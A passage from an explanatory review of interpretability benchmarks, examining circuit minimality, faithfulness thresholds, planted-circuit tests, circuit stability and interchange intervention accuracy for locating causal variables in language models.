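- A subset-minimal circuit becomes unfaithful if any group of components is removed, whatever the group's size.
- A cardinally minimal circuit is the smallest faithful circuit of all, or one of several with that size.

They illustrate the grades with a toy network that has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each either 0 or 1. Its six components combine through XOR, an operation that gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1, so two equal inputs cancel out.

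| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| *v*₁ | *x*₂ |
| *v*₂ and *v*₃ | *x*₁ each |
| *v*₄ and *v*₅ | *x*₁ XOR *x*₂ each |
| *v*₆ | always 0 |

The pairs cancel, so the whole network outputs *x*₂. A circuit counts as faithful if it also outputs *x*₂ for every input.

The full set of six components is quasi-minimal, since removing *v*₁ changes the output. It is not locally minimal, because removing *v*₆ changes nothing. The circuit {*v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃} is locally minimal, since removing any one of the three makes it unfaithful. But *v*₂ and *v*₃ cancel each other, and removing both leaves a faithful circuit, so {*v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃} is not subset-minimal. The circuit {*v*₂, *v*₄} is subset-minimal, because *x*₁ XOR (*x*₁ XOR *x*₂) equals *x*₂ and neither component works alone. But it is twice the size of {*v*₁}, the only cardinally minimal circuit.

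Suppressing heads can produce the same gap between local and subset minimality in language models. In the earlier example, two heads each promote "Mary" by 3 and one suppresses it by 2. Suppose a circuit is faithful if its *f* is from 0.75 to 1.25. All three heads together have an *f* of 1. Removing the suppressing head raises *f* to 1.5, and removing either promoting head lowers it to 0.25, so the three-head circuit is locally minimal. Yet one promoting head alone has an *f* of 0.75, which is also faithful. The cardinally minimal circuit therefore contains one head, although all three affect the model's answer. Pushing for the smallest faithful circuit can thus make an explanation less complete.

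The two grades would coincide if adding components to a faithful circuit could never make it unfaithful, a property that Hadad and colleagues call monotonicity and that both examples violate. If it held, then whenever removing a group of components left the circuit faithful, removing any one of them would too.

Stronger guarantees also take more computation. A binary search can find a quasi-minimal circuit, and the number of faithfulness checks it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of components. The algorithm that guarantees local minimality passes over the remaining components repeatedly until it can remove no more, and its number of checks can grow with the square of the number of components. For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, ignoring constant factors, the binary search needs about 15 checks and the other algorithm needs about a billion in the worst case. Hadad and colleagues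 ran their own experiments on vision models, where they could use formal verification software to prove that a circuit stays faithful over a continuous range of inputs.

### When the smaller circuit depends on the threshold

These grades all depend on how faithful a circuit has to be. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) shows how much that choice can matter. Elimadi asks whether adversarial training, which makes a model resist small, deliberately harmful changes to its input, also simplifies the model's mechanisms.

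Elimadi continued training GPT-2 small in two ways on the same billion tokens of text. The standard model received ordinary training. The robust model trained partly on word embeddings (the vectors that represent input words) that an attack had altered to make its predictions worse. Both models solved indirect object identification more than 99% of the time. By one common measure, the robust model was simpler. A sparse autoencoder trained on its activations had 1,196 features active at the relevant words, compared with 1,612 for the standard model.

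Elimadi then ranked the edges of each model with EAP-IG and recorded how many it took to reach each of five levels of faithfulness on 200 prompts.

| Faithfulness reached | Edges, standard model | Edges, robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The standard model needs about half as many edges as the robust model at 70%, but eight times as many at 95%, where its "circuit" is nearly half the network.

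The evidence for the difference at high faithfulness is much stronger than for the one at 70%. Elimadi tested only certain sizes, each roughly double the one before, so the real gap at 70% could be anywhere from very small to nearly fourfold. At 95%, the standard model needs more than 8,000 edges and the robust model at most 2,000, so the gap is at least fourfold. The robust model's advantage at 90% and 95% also appeared in all the other adversarially trained models and in a second pair trained on different text. The standard model's lead at 70% did not hold up as well. One of the other robust models also needed only 512 edges, and in the second pair the robust model needed 512 and the standard model 1,000. Elimadi also doesn't count anything below 85% faithfulness as a circuit. By that standard, the two models start out tied and the robust model needs far fewer edges as faithfulness rises,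 so there is no true reversal.

These counts come from one task, one small model and one method of ranking edges. Elimadi did not check that every edge was necessary, so 16,000 is an upper limit on the standard model's smallest circuit at 95% faithfulness. The real minimum could be much lower if EAP-IG ranked some important edges too low.

Even so, the study supports measuring circuits at many sizes. The standard model had the smaller circuit at the 70% level and the robust model had the smaller one at the 95% level, so the result of a benchmark that used only one of these levels would have depended on which it used. Averaging avoids that arbitrary choice but requires another, how to weight each size, which can also change the winner.

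Elimadi also reports an area under the faithfulness curve of 0.87 for the standard model and 0.60 for the robust one. The robust model reaches 95% faithfulness with about 6% of its edges. If it stayed at or above that level, its area on a linear axis would be at least 0.89, so Elimadi's calculation must give small circuits more weight than MIB does. Joining the published figures with straight lines on MIB's axis gives a rough CMD of 0.07 for the standard model and 0.05 or less for the robust one, so MIB's metric would probably reverse the order.

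An average also leaves out the information a user is likely to need. Someone who wants a rough sketch of a mechanism needs to know how faithful a circuit of a few dozen or a few hundred edges can be, while someone who wants a nearly complete account needs to know the size at which faithfulness reaches 95%. A user could estimate both from the ten measurements behind each MIB score, but not from CPR or CMD.

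## Correctness: whether a high-scoring circuit is the real mechanism

CPR and CMD measure what a circuit does after the evaluation has patched everything else. They don't establish that the model relies on that circuit when it runs normally. This matters when someone acts on a circuit, for example by disabling it to remove an unwanted behaviour. If the model has another way to produce the behaviour, disabling the circuit achieves little.

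### Two faithful circuits in one network

A network with two components shows the problem. Suppose the prompt carries a signal that is 1 in the original and 0 in the counterfactual. Component A copies the signal. Component B is a backup that copies the signal when A outputs 0 and outputs 0 otherwise. The network's answer is A + B.

| What computes normally | A | B | Answer | *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
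| The whole network | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only A (B patched) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only B (A patched) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The circuits {A} and {B} are equally faithful, and each needs two edges, one from the input and one to the answer. But in the untouched network, A produces the answer and B outputs 0 on both prompts. Patching one component at a time doesn't reveal this difference. Both components appear to have no effect, because B produces the answer when A is patched, and nothing changes when B is patched.

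Three further requirements help separate such cases. A circuit is necessary if removing it from an otherwise normal model destroys the behaviour. In this network {A, B} is necessary, but neither component is necessary on its own. A circuit is complete if it contains everything that takes part in the behaviour, including components that matter only when others fail. Wang and colleagues tested this in 2023 by removing the same heads from their circuit and from the full model, then checking that the two still behaved alike. Here, removing A changes the answer of the circuit {A} to 0 but leaves the full network's answer at 1, so {A} is incomplete. A circuit is unique if no other circuit meets the same criteria equally well. More than one circuit in this network is faithful. Requiring necessity and completeness as well leaves only {A, B}, but a researcher would still need to look at the unpatched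 activations to learn that A normally produces the answer.

### Testing methods on a planted circuit

Nobody knows the true circuit of an ordinary language model, so researchers cannot check a proposed circuit against it. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *InterpBench* by training small transformers to contain circuits chosen in advance.

Gupta and colleagues start with a diagram of the desired algorithm and assign each step to a component of the transformer. Training penalises wrong answers. It also swaps the value of a step in the diagram between two inputs, makes the matching swap in the transformer, and penalises any difference between the two results. With only these two penalties, unassigned components can still contribute to the computation. In one example, a three-node network computes 3*x* + 2. Its one assigned node passes every swap test, but the other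 two nodes also affect the output. They therefore added a third penalty, for any change in the answer when training swaps the activation of an unassigned component.

Of the 86 models in the collection, 85 implement short programs and one implements a simplified circuit for indirect object identification. Mueller and colleagues trained their own version of that last model for MIB, with six layers and four heads per layer.

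Mueller and colleagues knew which edges belonged to the circuit, so they could score each method's ranking of edges by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen correct edge ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one. If a method ranks five edges in the order correct, wrong, correct, wrong, wrong, there are six pairs of one correct and one wrong edge. The first correct edge ranks above all three wrong ones and the second ranks above two, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5. Computing AUROC requires no ablation and no choice of circuit size.

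The table shows Mueller and colleagues' results for AUROC on the planted circuit and CMD on the same task in two ordinary models. Higher AUROC and lower CMD are better.

| Method | AUROC, planted circuit | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, optimal values | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
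| EAP, counterfactual values | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Neuron attribution with integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Neuron attribution | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

Exact patching has the best CMD for GPT-2 small but the worst AUROC, below even a random ranking. EAP with average values has the second-best AUROC but a poor CMD for GPT-2 small. Excluding the random ranking, the rank correlation between AUROC and GPT-2 small CMD is about zero.

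For Qwen, by contrast, methods with a better CMD also tend to have a better AUROC (a rank correlation of about 0.65), and exact patching does badly on both. The two CMD columns correlate only moderately with each other (0.47), although they use the same task and formula. Some of the conflict between CMD and AUROC may therefore come from comparing different models. Mueller and colleagues report no CMD for the planted model, and computing both scores on it would be a more direct test.

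Mueller and colleagues suggest the same two reasons for exact patching's low AUROC as for its poor CMD on Qwen: it used fewer examples and tested each edge separately. Having fewer examples doesn't explain the score very well. It adds noise, which should pull AUROC towards 0.5, but exact patching scored 0.28, so far below 0.5 that reversing its ranking would give 0.72. Either something systematic pushed the correct edges towards the bottom, or the planted circuit has so few edges that chance can change the score a lot. Chance does seem to matter, since the three random rankings averaged 0.44 instead of 0.5. The seven methods between 0.71 and 0.81 are probably too close to rank.

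Gupta and colleagues found that EAP performed poorly on their models with planted circuits and that EAP-IG was a strong contender. On MIB's planted-circuit model, however, ordinary EAP scored slightly higher than EAP-IG-inputs, so one planted circuit is not enough to establish which method is more accurate.

Planted circuits also differ from those that develop in ordinary training. The penalties prevent backups from forming outside the circuit, so a high AUROC is no evidence that a method can handle backups. In Gupta and colleagues' version of the indirect object model, each step corresponds to a whole layer. Training doesn't require every head in that layer to take part, so the answer key may count some unused edges as correct.

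To test how realistic their models are, Gupta and colleagues ablated the components that a discovery method had rejected and measured the remaining accuracy on eleven tasks. The accuracy of their models followed that of ordinarily trained models more closely than the accuracy of transformers compiled directly from the programs did. This supports using planted models to compare methods, at least on tasks this simple.

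### Whether a method finds the same circuit twice

For ordinary models, researchers can apply a weaker test. If a method has found the mechanism, it should find it again after small changes to the experiment.

Doubts on this point are older than MIB. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identified six choices in any test of faithfulness:

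- how finely to divide the model
- whether to patch components, edges or whole paths
- which replacement values to use
- at which words to patch
- whether to destroy the original information or restore it
- whether to patch the circuit or everything outside it

No two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed had made the same six choices. When they retested published circuits, including the one for identifying indirect objects, the faithfulness scores depended heavily on these choices, partly because the choices change what the circuit has to do. Replacing activations outside the circuit with their averages preserves whatever the prompts have in common, such as their grammar, so the circuit only has to supply what varies, whereas replacing them with zeros means it has to supply the grammar too.

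*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026; first released October 2025) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts and examines how much it varies. The researchers first computed the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on each prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. For EAP's estimates of these effects, it was often larger than the mean. The true effects therefore vary considerably, and EAP's approximation adds noise.

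They then resampled the prompts 100 times and searched for a circuit each time, using three tasks and three models (GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2 1B). They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. It averaged 0.56, which for two circuits of equal size means sharing about 72% of their edges. The average was 0.79 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts.

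Changing the method's settings could have a much larger effect. In one task, Llama must give a year later than the one in the prompt. On this task, two versions of EAP-IG-inputs, which differed in how they averaged scores and patched activations, produced circuits with a Jaccard index of 0.086. Judging from the published sizes, one circuit had 10 edges, the other had 28, and they shared only 3. Both were moderately faithful, giving the same answer as the model on about 80% of prompts.

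Other results in the study are weaker evidence against uniqueness, because two poor explanations can easily differ even when there is only one good one. The lowest overlap, 0.071 on the indirect object task, is between circuits of 9 and 6 edges that disagreed with the model on more than two thirds of prompts. Even the resampled circuits disagreed with the model on 44% of prompts on average.

Méloux and colleagues distinguish two possible causes of instability. Several circuits may fit equally well, and no amount of data could decide between them, as with {A} and {B}. Or the estimate may be noisy, in which case more data or a better method would help. Their experiments measure the instability but don't separate the two causes.

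Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reduced the noise by changing the estimate. EAP-IG gives every step between the counterfactual and the original equal weight, but an activation may do most of its changing in a few of those steps. Their method, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change during that step:

EAP-IG score = (total change in activation) × (average gradient)

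CEAP score = sum over steps of (gradient × change in activation during the step)

Suppose an activation rises by 0.9 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 2, and by 0.1 in the second, where the gradient is 0. The output rises by 1.8. CEAP gives this value, while EAP-IG multiplies the total rise by the average gradient and gives 1 × (2 + 0)/2 = 1. Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts for each of three tasks and tested four models. CEAP's circuits from different prompt sets overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, at similar faithfulness, so at least some of the instability comes from the estimator.

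Even with a better estimator, the circuit found can still depend on how the task is phrased. Wu and colleagues also found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on subject-verb agreement, where GPT-2 small has to choose a singular or plural verb. The sentence templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. This is compatible with the high overlap Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases, because they averaged scores over a whole dataset before selecting a circuit, which can hide differences between templates.

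Wu and colleagues conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, since there are endless ways to phrase the task. If they are right, the single circuit that MIB requires for each task may be a blend of several. Their evidence is mostly differences in edges between circuits, but they also report a case where the difference affected behaviour. When they used a circuit found on one prompt to push the model towards plural verbs on another, the model moved towards singular verbs instead.

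They also explain why faithfulness on a single prompt is so erratic. On one prompt, |1 − *f*| was 0.267 for a circuit of 31 edges but about 80 for a larger circuit. Such extreme values usually occurred on prompts where the full model's effect, the denominator of *f*, was close to zero. Suppose the omitted edges contribute −0.1 in total, so that the circuit's effect is always 0.1 higher than the full model's. If the circuit contributes 4, the full model's effect is 3.9 and *f* is 1.03. If the circuit contributes 0.11, the full model's effect is 0.01 and *f* is 11.

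Small circuits are at a further disadvantage on such prompts. Wu and colleagues found that when the model's overall effect is weaker, the most important edges lose much more of their contribution than the minor ones, so the omitted edges account for a larger share of what remains. A very bad score on one prompt is therefore poor evidence that the circuit has missed an important component. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* proposes comparing answers, which avoids the division.

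### Different edges, same behaviour

Low overlap would matter less if the different circuits did the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. Given a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C", the model has to continue with D. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rarer to very common, plus a mixed control. They extracted three circuits per condition in each of five Pythia models (open models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), 75 in total. To do this they used ACDC, an algorithm that tests each edge in turn and removes it if patching it changes the model's output by less than a set threshold.

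In the largest model, circuits from different frequency bands had about as little edge overlap as circuits from different samples of the same band, with average Jaccard indices of 0.37 and 0.39. The low overlap between bands therefore did not show that the circuits were specialised. Despite their different edges, circuits from the same band performed almost identically. Across the five models, a circuit tested on another sample from its band kept between 99% and 102% of its accuracy on average. Edges that appeared in only one band's circuits also helped on the other bands, with 81% to 97% of the benefit they had on their own band. In the four larger models, the edges shared by at least three of the five conditions alone recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

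To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on the cue, the model had to copy from the prompt or recall a memorised pairing. In six of the transformers, direct ablation confirmed that the rules depended on different components. Circuits for the two rules overlapped little (Jaccard index 0.21), and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

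The study supports a more favourable reading of unstable circuits, in which a method selects different replaceable edges each time but still finds the same mechanism. In its necessity tests, removing any one of the 75 circuits reduced the model's accuracy to 0.44% or less. If two of them had been complete alternatives, like {A} and {B}, the model should have been able to use one after losing the other. It is more likely that the circuits share the essential edges and differ in the replaceable ones.

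This reading may not extend to Wu and colleagues' templates. Bayat Makou and colleagues chose the copying task because it keeps the required computation fixed, and their only replication on another language task was a smaller study of subject-verb agreement. A model could still use different mechanisms for different phrasings. Running the same transfer tests on the template circuits would help show whether they differ in function or only in edges.

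In the four larger models, EAP-IG's circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC's circuits of the same size. EAP-IG scores each edge separately, while ACDC tests each removal in a model that has already lost other edges. EAP-IG led MIB's first results, but it evidently doesn't find the best small circuit for every task.

### Checks that a leaderboard could adopt

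*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) proposes three checks for circuits that score well on faithfulness. The method uses reinforcement learning to train a single policy that prunes edges from GPT-2 small. The reward is based on faithfulness and size, so the policy might learn to exploit it without finding the real mechanism. The checks are whether a circuit contains the components that earlier researchers identified, whether removing it destroys the behaviour, and whether a random circuit of the same size works as well.

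The policy was trained on twelve behaviours and tested on seven new ones. Six of the new behaviours had known components, 44 in total, and the policy's circuits included 42 of them. Khadka's faithfulness score compares the probabilities that a circuit and the full model give to every possible next word. A perfect match scores 1 and an empty circuit scores 0. Removing the policy's circuits from the model lowered the score to between −0.05 and 0.04, and random circuits scored 0.00.

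Two of these checks are easier to pass than they look. The circuits had between 480 and 1,175 edges in a model with only 156 heads and MLPs, so they could include most of the 44 known components without distinguishing them from the rest, just as the full model would include all 44. A stricter check would also count the components in the circuit that no earlier study had identified.

Random circuits are a weak baseline because a few hundred edges chosen at random from about 32,000 will rarely connect the input to the output in a useful way. All 75 of Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits beat 100 random circuits of the same size. Khadka also used a harder baseline, the same number of top-ranked edges from EAP-IG, and the policy's circuits were at least as faithful on nine of ten behaviours.

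A test of necessity would be the easiest useful addition to MIB. The organisers already have each entrant's edges, so they would only need to run the model again with the patching reversed, giving the circuit counterfactual values and letting everything else compute normally. This would roughly double the compute needed for evaluation and require no extra work from entrants. The test would reject both {A} and {B}, and it would give credit for the kind of damage that JuntaLearner looks for in training. The organisers would have to weigh the result against circuit size, because removing half of a model's edges would destroy almost any behaviour.

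A full test of completeness is impractical because a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets. The organisers could instead remove each of 20 random groups of heads from both the circuit and the model. This would take 40 extra evaluations per circuit, but it could easily miss a particular pair of backup heads.

The organisers would need to evaluate random circuits only once, because they could reuse the results for every edge-level entry. Testing 100 random circuits at each of MIB's nine sizes would take 900 evaluations per pair of model and task, or 10,800 for all twelve pairs. Comparing entries with these circuits would catch broken submissions but do little to rank the others.

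Checking for known parts takes almost no computing once there is an answer key, but producing the key takes much more. Gupta and colleagues' models usually took one to eight hours each to train on a single GPU, while MIB's planted model took 70 hours on a faster one. The existing 86 models are public, so a leaderboard would need new ones with hidden keys. A dozen models like MIB's would take about 840 GPU-hours. The organisers could also compute both CMD and AUROC on these models to find out whether one predicts the other.

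Stability is harder to add because entrants upload circuits, not code, and would have to do the repeated runs themselves. Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 resamples and tentatively suggest an average Jaccard index above 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Attribution methods would need little extra compute because they average scores over prompts, so an entrant could save each prompt's scores and resample those without running the model again. ACDC and learned masks would have to be rerun for each resample. Bayat Makou and colleagues' extraction took about 736 GPU-hours for 75 circuits, or roughly ten GPU-hours per circuit, so 100 resamples would take about 1,000 GPU-hours for one pair of model and task.

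The 0.8 threshold could also reject good circuits. Repeated extractions averaged less than 0.8 in all five Pythia models, even though the circuits performed similarly. A leaderboard could instead require three runs per entry and test each run's circuit on the prompts used for the other runs.

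## Interchange intervention accuracy: scoring the search for a causal variable

MIB's second leaderboard ranks methods for locating causal variables, such as the carried digit in addition. It tests each method by taking the features that supposedly hold the variable and swapping them between two prompts.

### One swap in full

For each task, the benchmark supplies a causal model, which is a short procedure with named variables, each calculated from earlier ones. For two-digit addition, Mueller and colleagues use the method taught at school. The carry is 1 if the units digits add up to more than 9, and 0 otherwise. The last digit of the answer depends only on the units digits, and the digits before it are the sum of the tens digits and the carry.

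Their worked example has 17 + 25 as the base input, which the model has to answer, and 30 + 47 as the counterfactual. Swapping the carry in the causal model takes only arithmetic. The units in 17 + 25 add up to 12, so the carry is 1. In 30 + 47 they add up to 7, so the carry is 0. The swap replaces the 1 with the 0. The last digit is still 2, the tens come to 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, and the predicted output is 32 instead of 42.

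The matching swap in the language model has four steps.

1. Run the model on 30 + 47 and store the hidden vector at the second number in a chosen layer.
2. Use the featurizer to convert this vector to new coordinates, and read off the two that supposedly hold the carry.
3. Run the model on 17 + 25, convert the vector at the same place, and overwrite those two coordinates with the stored values.
4. Convert the result back into an ordinary hidden vector and let the model finish.

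The swap succeeds if the model answers 32. An answer of 42 would mean the swapped features made no difference, and 77 would mean they brought over the whole answer to 30 + 47.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps that succeed over a dataset *D* of base inputs *b* and counterfactuals *c*:

IIA = (1/|*D*|) Σ [*H*(*b*; *X* ← *X*(*c*)) = *N*(*b*; Π ← Π(*c*))]

Here *H* is the causal model, *X* the variable, *N* the network and Π the proposed features. The arrow means setting a variable or feature to its value on the counterfactual. The square bracket equals 1 if the two outputs are the same and 0 if they differ.

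DAS, the method that learns a rotation of the vector, looks for *k* perpendicular directions *u*₁ to *u*ₖ, each of length 1, that hold the variable. The swap replaces the base vector *h*(*b*) with

*h*(*b*) + Σ (*u*ᵢ·*h*(*c*) − *u*ᵢ·*h*(*b*)) *u*ᵢ

Suppose a vector has two entries, (3, 1) on the base input and (1, 1) on the counterfactual, and the model stores the carry in their sum. The swap has to change the sum from 4 to 2 and leave the difference between the entries at 2, which gives (2, 0). Exchanging the original entries, separately or together, can't produce that vector, but DAS can because it can use the diagonal as one of its directions.

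### The baseline results

Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with swapping the full vector and with learned masks over the vector's raw dimensions, its principal components and the features of a public SAE. On most tasks they tried a few word positions at each layer and kept the best one. The table gives IIA in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The scores for answer letter and answer position come from the easier science questions.

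| Method | Answer letter, Gemma | Answer position, Gemma | Carry, Gemma | Carry, Llama | Country of a city, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 88 (94) | 76 (88) | 31 (35) | 54 (65) | 57 (67) |
| Raw dimensions | 82 (99) | 63 (80) | 33 (43) | 47 (58) | 53 (65) |
| Principal components | 78 (98) | 64 (81) | 32 (44) | 37 (56) | 47 (53) |
| SAE features | 70 (89) | 54 (70) | 32 (44) | 38 (55) | 49 (56) |
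| Full vector | 63 (100) | 43 (74) | 29 (35) | 35 (45) | 49 (57) |

DAS has the highest average in 17 of the 18 combinations of model, task and variable that Mueller and colleagues scored with IIA. The exception is the carry variable in Gemma, where they describe all results as at chance. They see only faint signs of a carry variable in Llama.

They also conclude that SAE features are no better than raw dimensions, which understates the difference. The SAE average is lower in all 16 combinations where they tested both, by about 7 points on average. At the best layer, however, SAE features score one point higher in three combinations.

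DAS's lead is expected, since it trains its directions to produce the agreement that IIA measures. It also learns more parameters than a mask does. For the carry in Llama, DAS learns 16 directions of 4,096 numbers each, or 65,536 in total, while a mask over the raw dimensions has 4,096. Mueller and colleagues treat the DAS score as a ceiling against which to compare featurizers that learn without a causal model.

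### Scores that need no understanding

Some swaps get a high IIA without isolating a causal variable. In the multiple-choice tasks, the causal model first finds the position of the right option and then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the base question lists gray, black, white and brown as A, B, C and D, and the right answer is brown (D). The counterfactual labels its options E, Z, F and L and puts brown third, so its answer is F. Swapping in the counterfactual's position should make the model answer C, the third letter in the base question, while swapping in its letter should make the model answer F.

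Swapping the full vector at the last word of the final layer also gives F, because the model computes its answer from that vector. Mueller and colleagues point out that this guarantees success on the answer letter there. The full-vector swap is the crudest baseline, yet it scores 100% at its best layer, while DAS scores 94%. The test of the answer position is more informative. The full-vector swap scores only 74% at its best layer on that test, against 88% for DAS, because it also transfers the letter.

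Even for position, the best-layer score doesn't always distinguish the methods. When Qwen answers multiple-choice questions about colours, swapping the full vector at the best layer scores 99% for position, and the other methods score 99% or 100%. The vector in that layer probably holds the position and little else that affects the answer, which is a useful finding about Qwen.

A swap with no effect would also succeed about half of the time on RAVEL, the dataset about cities. Half of the base prompts are about the attribute being swapped, so the answer should change, and the other half are about a different attribute, so it should stay the same. For example, if the prompt is "Paris is on the continent of" and the counterfactual is about Tokyo, swapping the continent should change the answer to "Asia", while swapping the country should leave it as "Europe". The SAE average of 49% for the country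 in Gemma is therefore no better than leaving the model alone, and the 57% for DAS is only a little better.

The carry has a similar problem. Half of its test pairs are random, and about half of those have the same carry in both sums, so a swap with no effect would again succeed on about half of the random pairs. The remaining pairs always differ in the carry, so the swap would always fail on them, and its overall score would be about 25%.

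The pairs that always differ in the carry also have a flaw. In one pair, the base is 17 + 75 and the counterfactual is 11 + 71. Removing the carry from 17 + 75 gives 82, which is also the answer to 11 + 71. A featurizer that moved the whole answer would pass this test without finding the carry, and could score about 50% overall even if it failed on nearly all the random pairs. Llama's average with DAS is hardly higher, at 54%. Mueller and colleagues noticed the problem when they looked at the two sets of pairs separately. DAS seemed to find the carry in Llama's middle layers on the targeted pairs, but it failed completely on the random ones. They think DAS had found the tens digit of the answer.

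Indirect object identification needs another score, because its causal model predicts a logit difference instead of a word. The prediction is

0.048 + 2.005 *P* + 0.768 *T*

where *P* and *T* are normally 1. A swap that reverses the position of the repeated name changes *P* to −1, and one that reverses its identity changes *T* to −1. The score is the mean squared error, so lower is better. For the name's identity it is 2.08 with DAS and 2.82 when the swap moves an attention head's full output. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 1.4 and 1.7. Reversing the identity changes the prediction by only 1.5, so even the best method's typical error is about as large as the effect it is supposed to reproduce.

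### Average layer or best layer

Ranking methods by their average score instead of their score at the best layer can reverse the order, as it does for the answer letter. The MIB leaderboard aggregates over layers and word positions, which favours methods that find a variable almost everywhere. Someone who wants to monitor or edit the variable needs only one layer where the method works.

An average also includes layers where the model may not have computed the variable yet. DAS scores well on the answer letter in nearly every layer, but one of the positions it can use is the correct letter in the question. In the first few layers, the vector at that position probably holds little besides the letter, so swapping it is close to editing the question. Some of DAS's advantage may come from such layers, where a high score is weak evidence about how the model chooses its answer.

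The best-layer score avoids averaging over irrelevant layers, but it can reward success at the output, where success is guaranteed. It is also the highest of 26 layer scores in Gemma or 32 in Llama, so chance can inflate it. Plotting IIA by layer, as Mueller and colleagues do for some variables, shows where a variable appears and whether its score depends on a single layer.

### What a low score means

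The methods may score poorly on the carry because the model stores it in a form they can't isolate. Mueller and colleagues suggest that a non-linear featurizer might do better, though the one Arad and colleagues report for the carry in the 2025 contest averaged 53% in Llama, about the same as DAS. Llama processes a two-digit number as one unit of text, while Gemma processes each digit separately. Mueller and colleagues think this difference is the likely reason for the gap between the two models' scores.

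The model may also not compute a carry. It could answer 17 + 25 by estimating that the sum is between 38 and 47 and separately working out that it ends in 2. Only 42 fits both, so the model gets the answer without a carry. A perfect method should then get a low score, and a high score would be misleading. A low IIA therefore doesn't show whether the method is poor or the hypothesis is wrong, unless another method succeeds on the same variable.

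IIA tests one variable at a time, so a high score for the answer position doesn't confirm the rest of the causal model. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the network's full procedure may differ from the hypothesis even when intervening on one variable changes its behaviour predictably.

The score also covers only prompts that the model gets right, because Mueller and colleagues remove every pair in which it answers either the base input or the counterfactual incorrectly. They need some such filter because the causal model never makes mistakes, so a failed swap on a sum the language model can't do would prove nothing. But the filter can remove a lot of data. Gemma gets 65% of the additions right, so if its errors on the two sums in a pair were independent, only about 42% of pairs would remain. A good IIA is therefore no evidence about what happens when the model makes a mistake, which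 is often what a user wants to explain. Mueller and colleagues suggest extending the track to cover failures.

### How much the result counts against sparse autoencoders

The track tests SAEs only on variables that researchers have named in advance. Researchers also use SAEs to find variables that nobody has named, for instance when auditing a model for hidden behaviour, and IIA does not measure how well SAEs do this. Mueller and colleagues therefore question only the usefulness of SAEs "as featurizers for known causal variables".

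SAEs are also at a disadvantage because converting a vector to SAE features and back loses information. To make the conversion invertible, Mueller and colleagues add the lost part of the base vector back after each swap. If that part contains some of the variable, the swap can't transfer it. Anyone who edits a model through SAE features has to deal with this limitation, but it means that a low score could come from poor reconstruction as well as from poorly chosen features.

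The result is still evidence against the stronger claim that SAE features are the variables a model computes with. A city's country is the kind of concept one would expect an SAE to represent with a few features. Even with labelled examples available for finding those features, the mask did slightly better with raw dimensions than with SAE features.

SAEs also did badly in a test of steering, which means changing a model's activations to influence what it writes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) took 500 concepts for each test, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from published descriptions of SAE features in Gemma-2 2B and 9B. Each method had to detect text about a concept and steer the model to include it in its answers. Another language model rated the steered answers from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The final score was the harmonic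 mean, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 gave 1.5, and a single 0 gave 0. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered best, followed by fine-tuning. For detection, one of the best methods was to subtract the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. SAEs were not competitive at either task, even though the concepts came from their own feature lists.

Those lists may have been part of the problem. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled SAE features with a supervised procedure, and the SAEs then performed nearly as well on the same steering benchmark as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters. They call this a partial rebuttal. Their finding does less to explain the MIB result, because MIB's mask already uses supervision to select SAE features by their effect on the answer and never uses their labels.

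SAEBench, a 2025 benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues, evaluates only SAEs, according to Mueller and colleagues. So it can help someone choose between two SAEs but not between an SAE and another kind of featurizer.

### Individual neurons as an alternative

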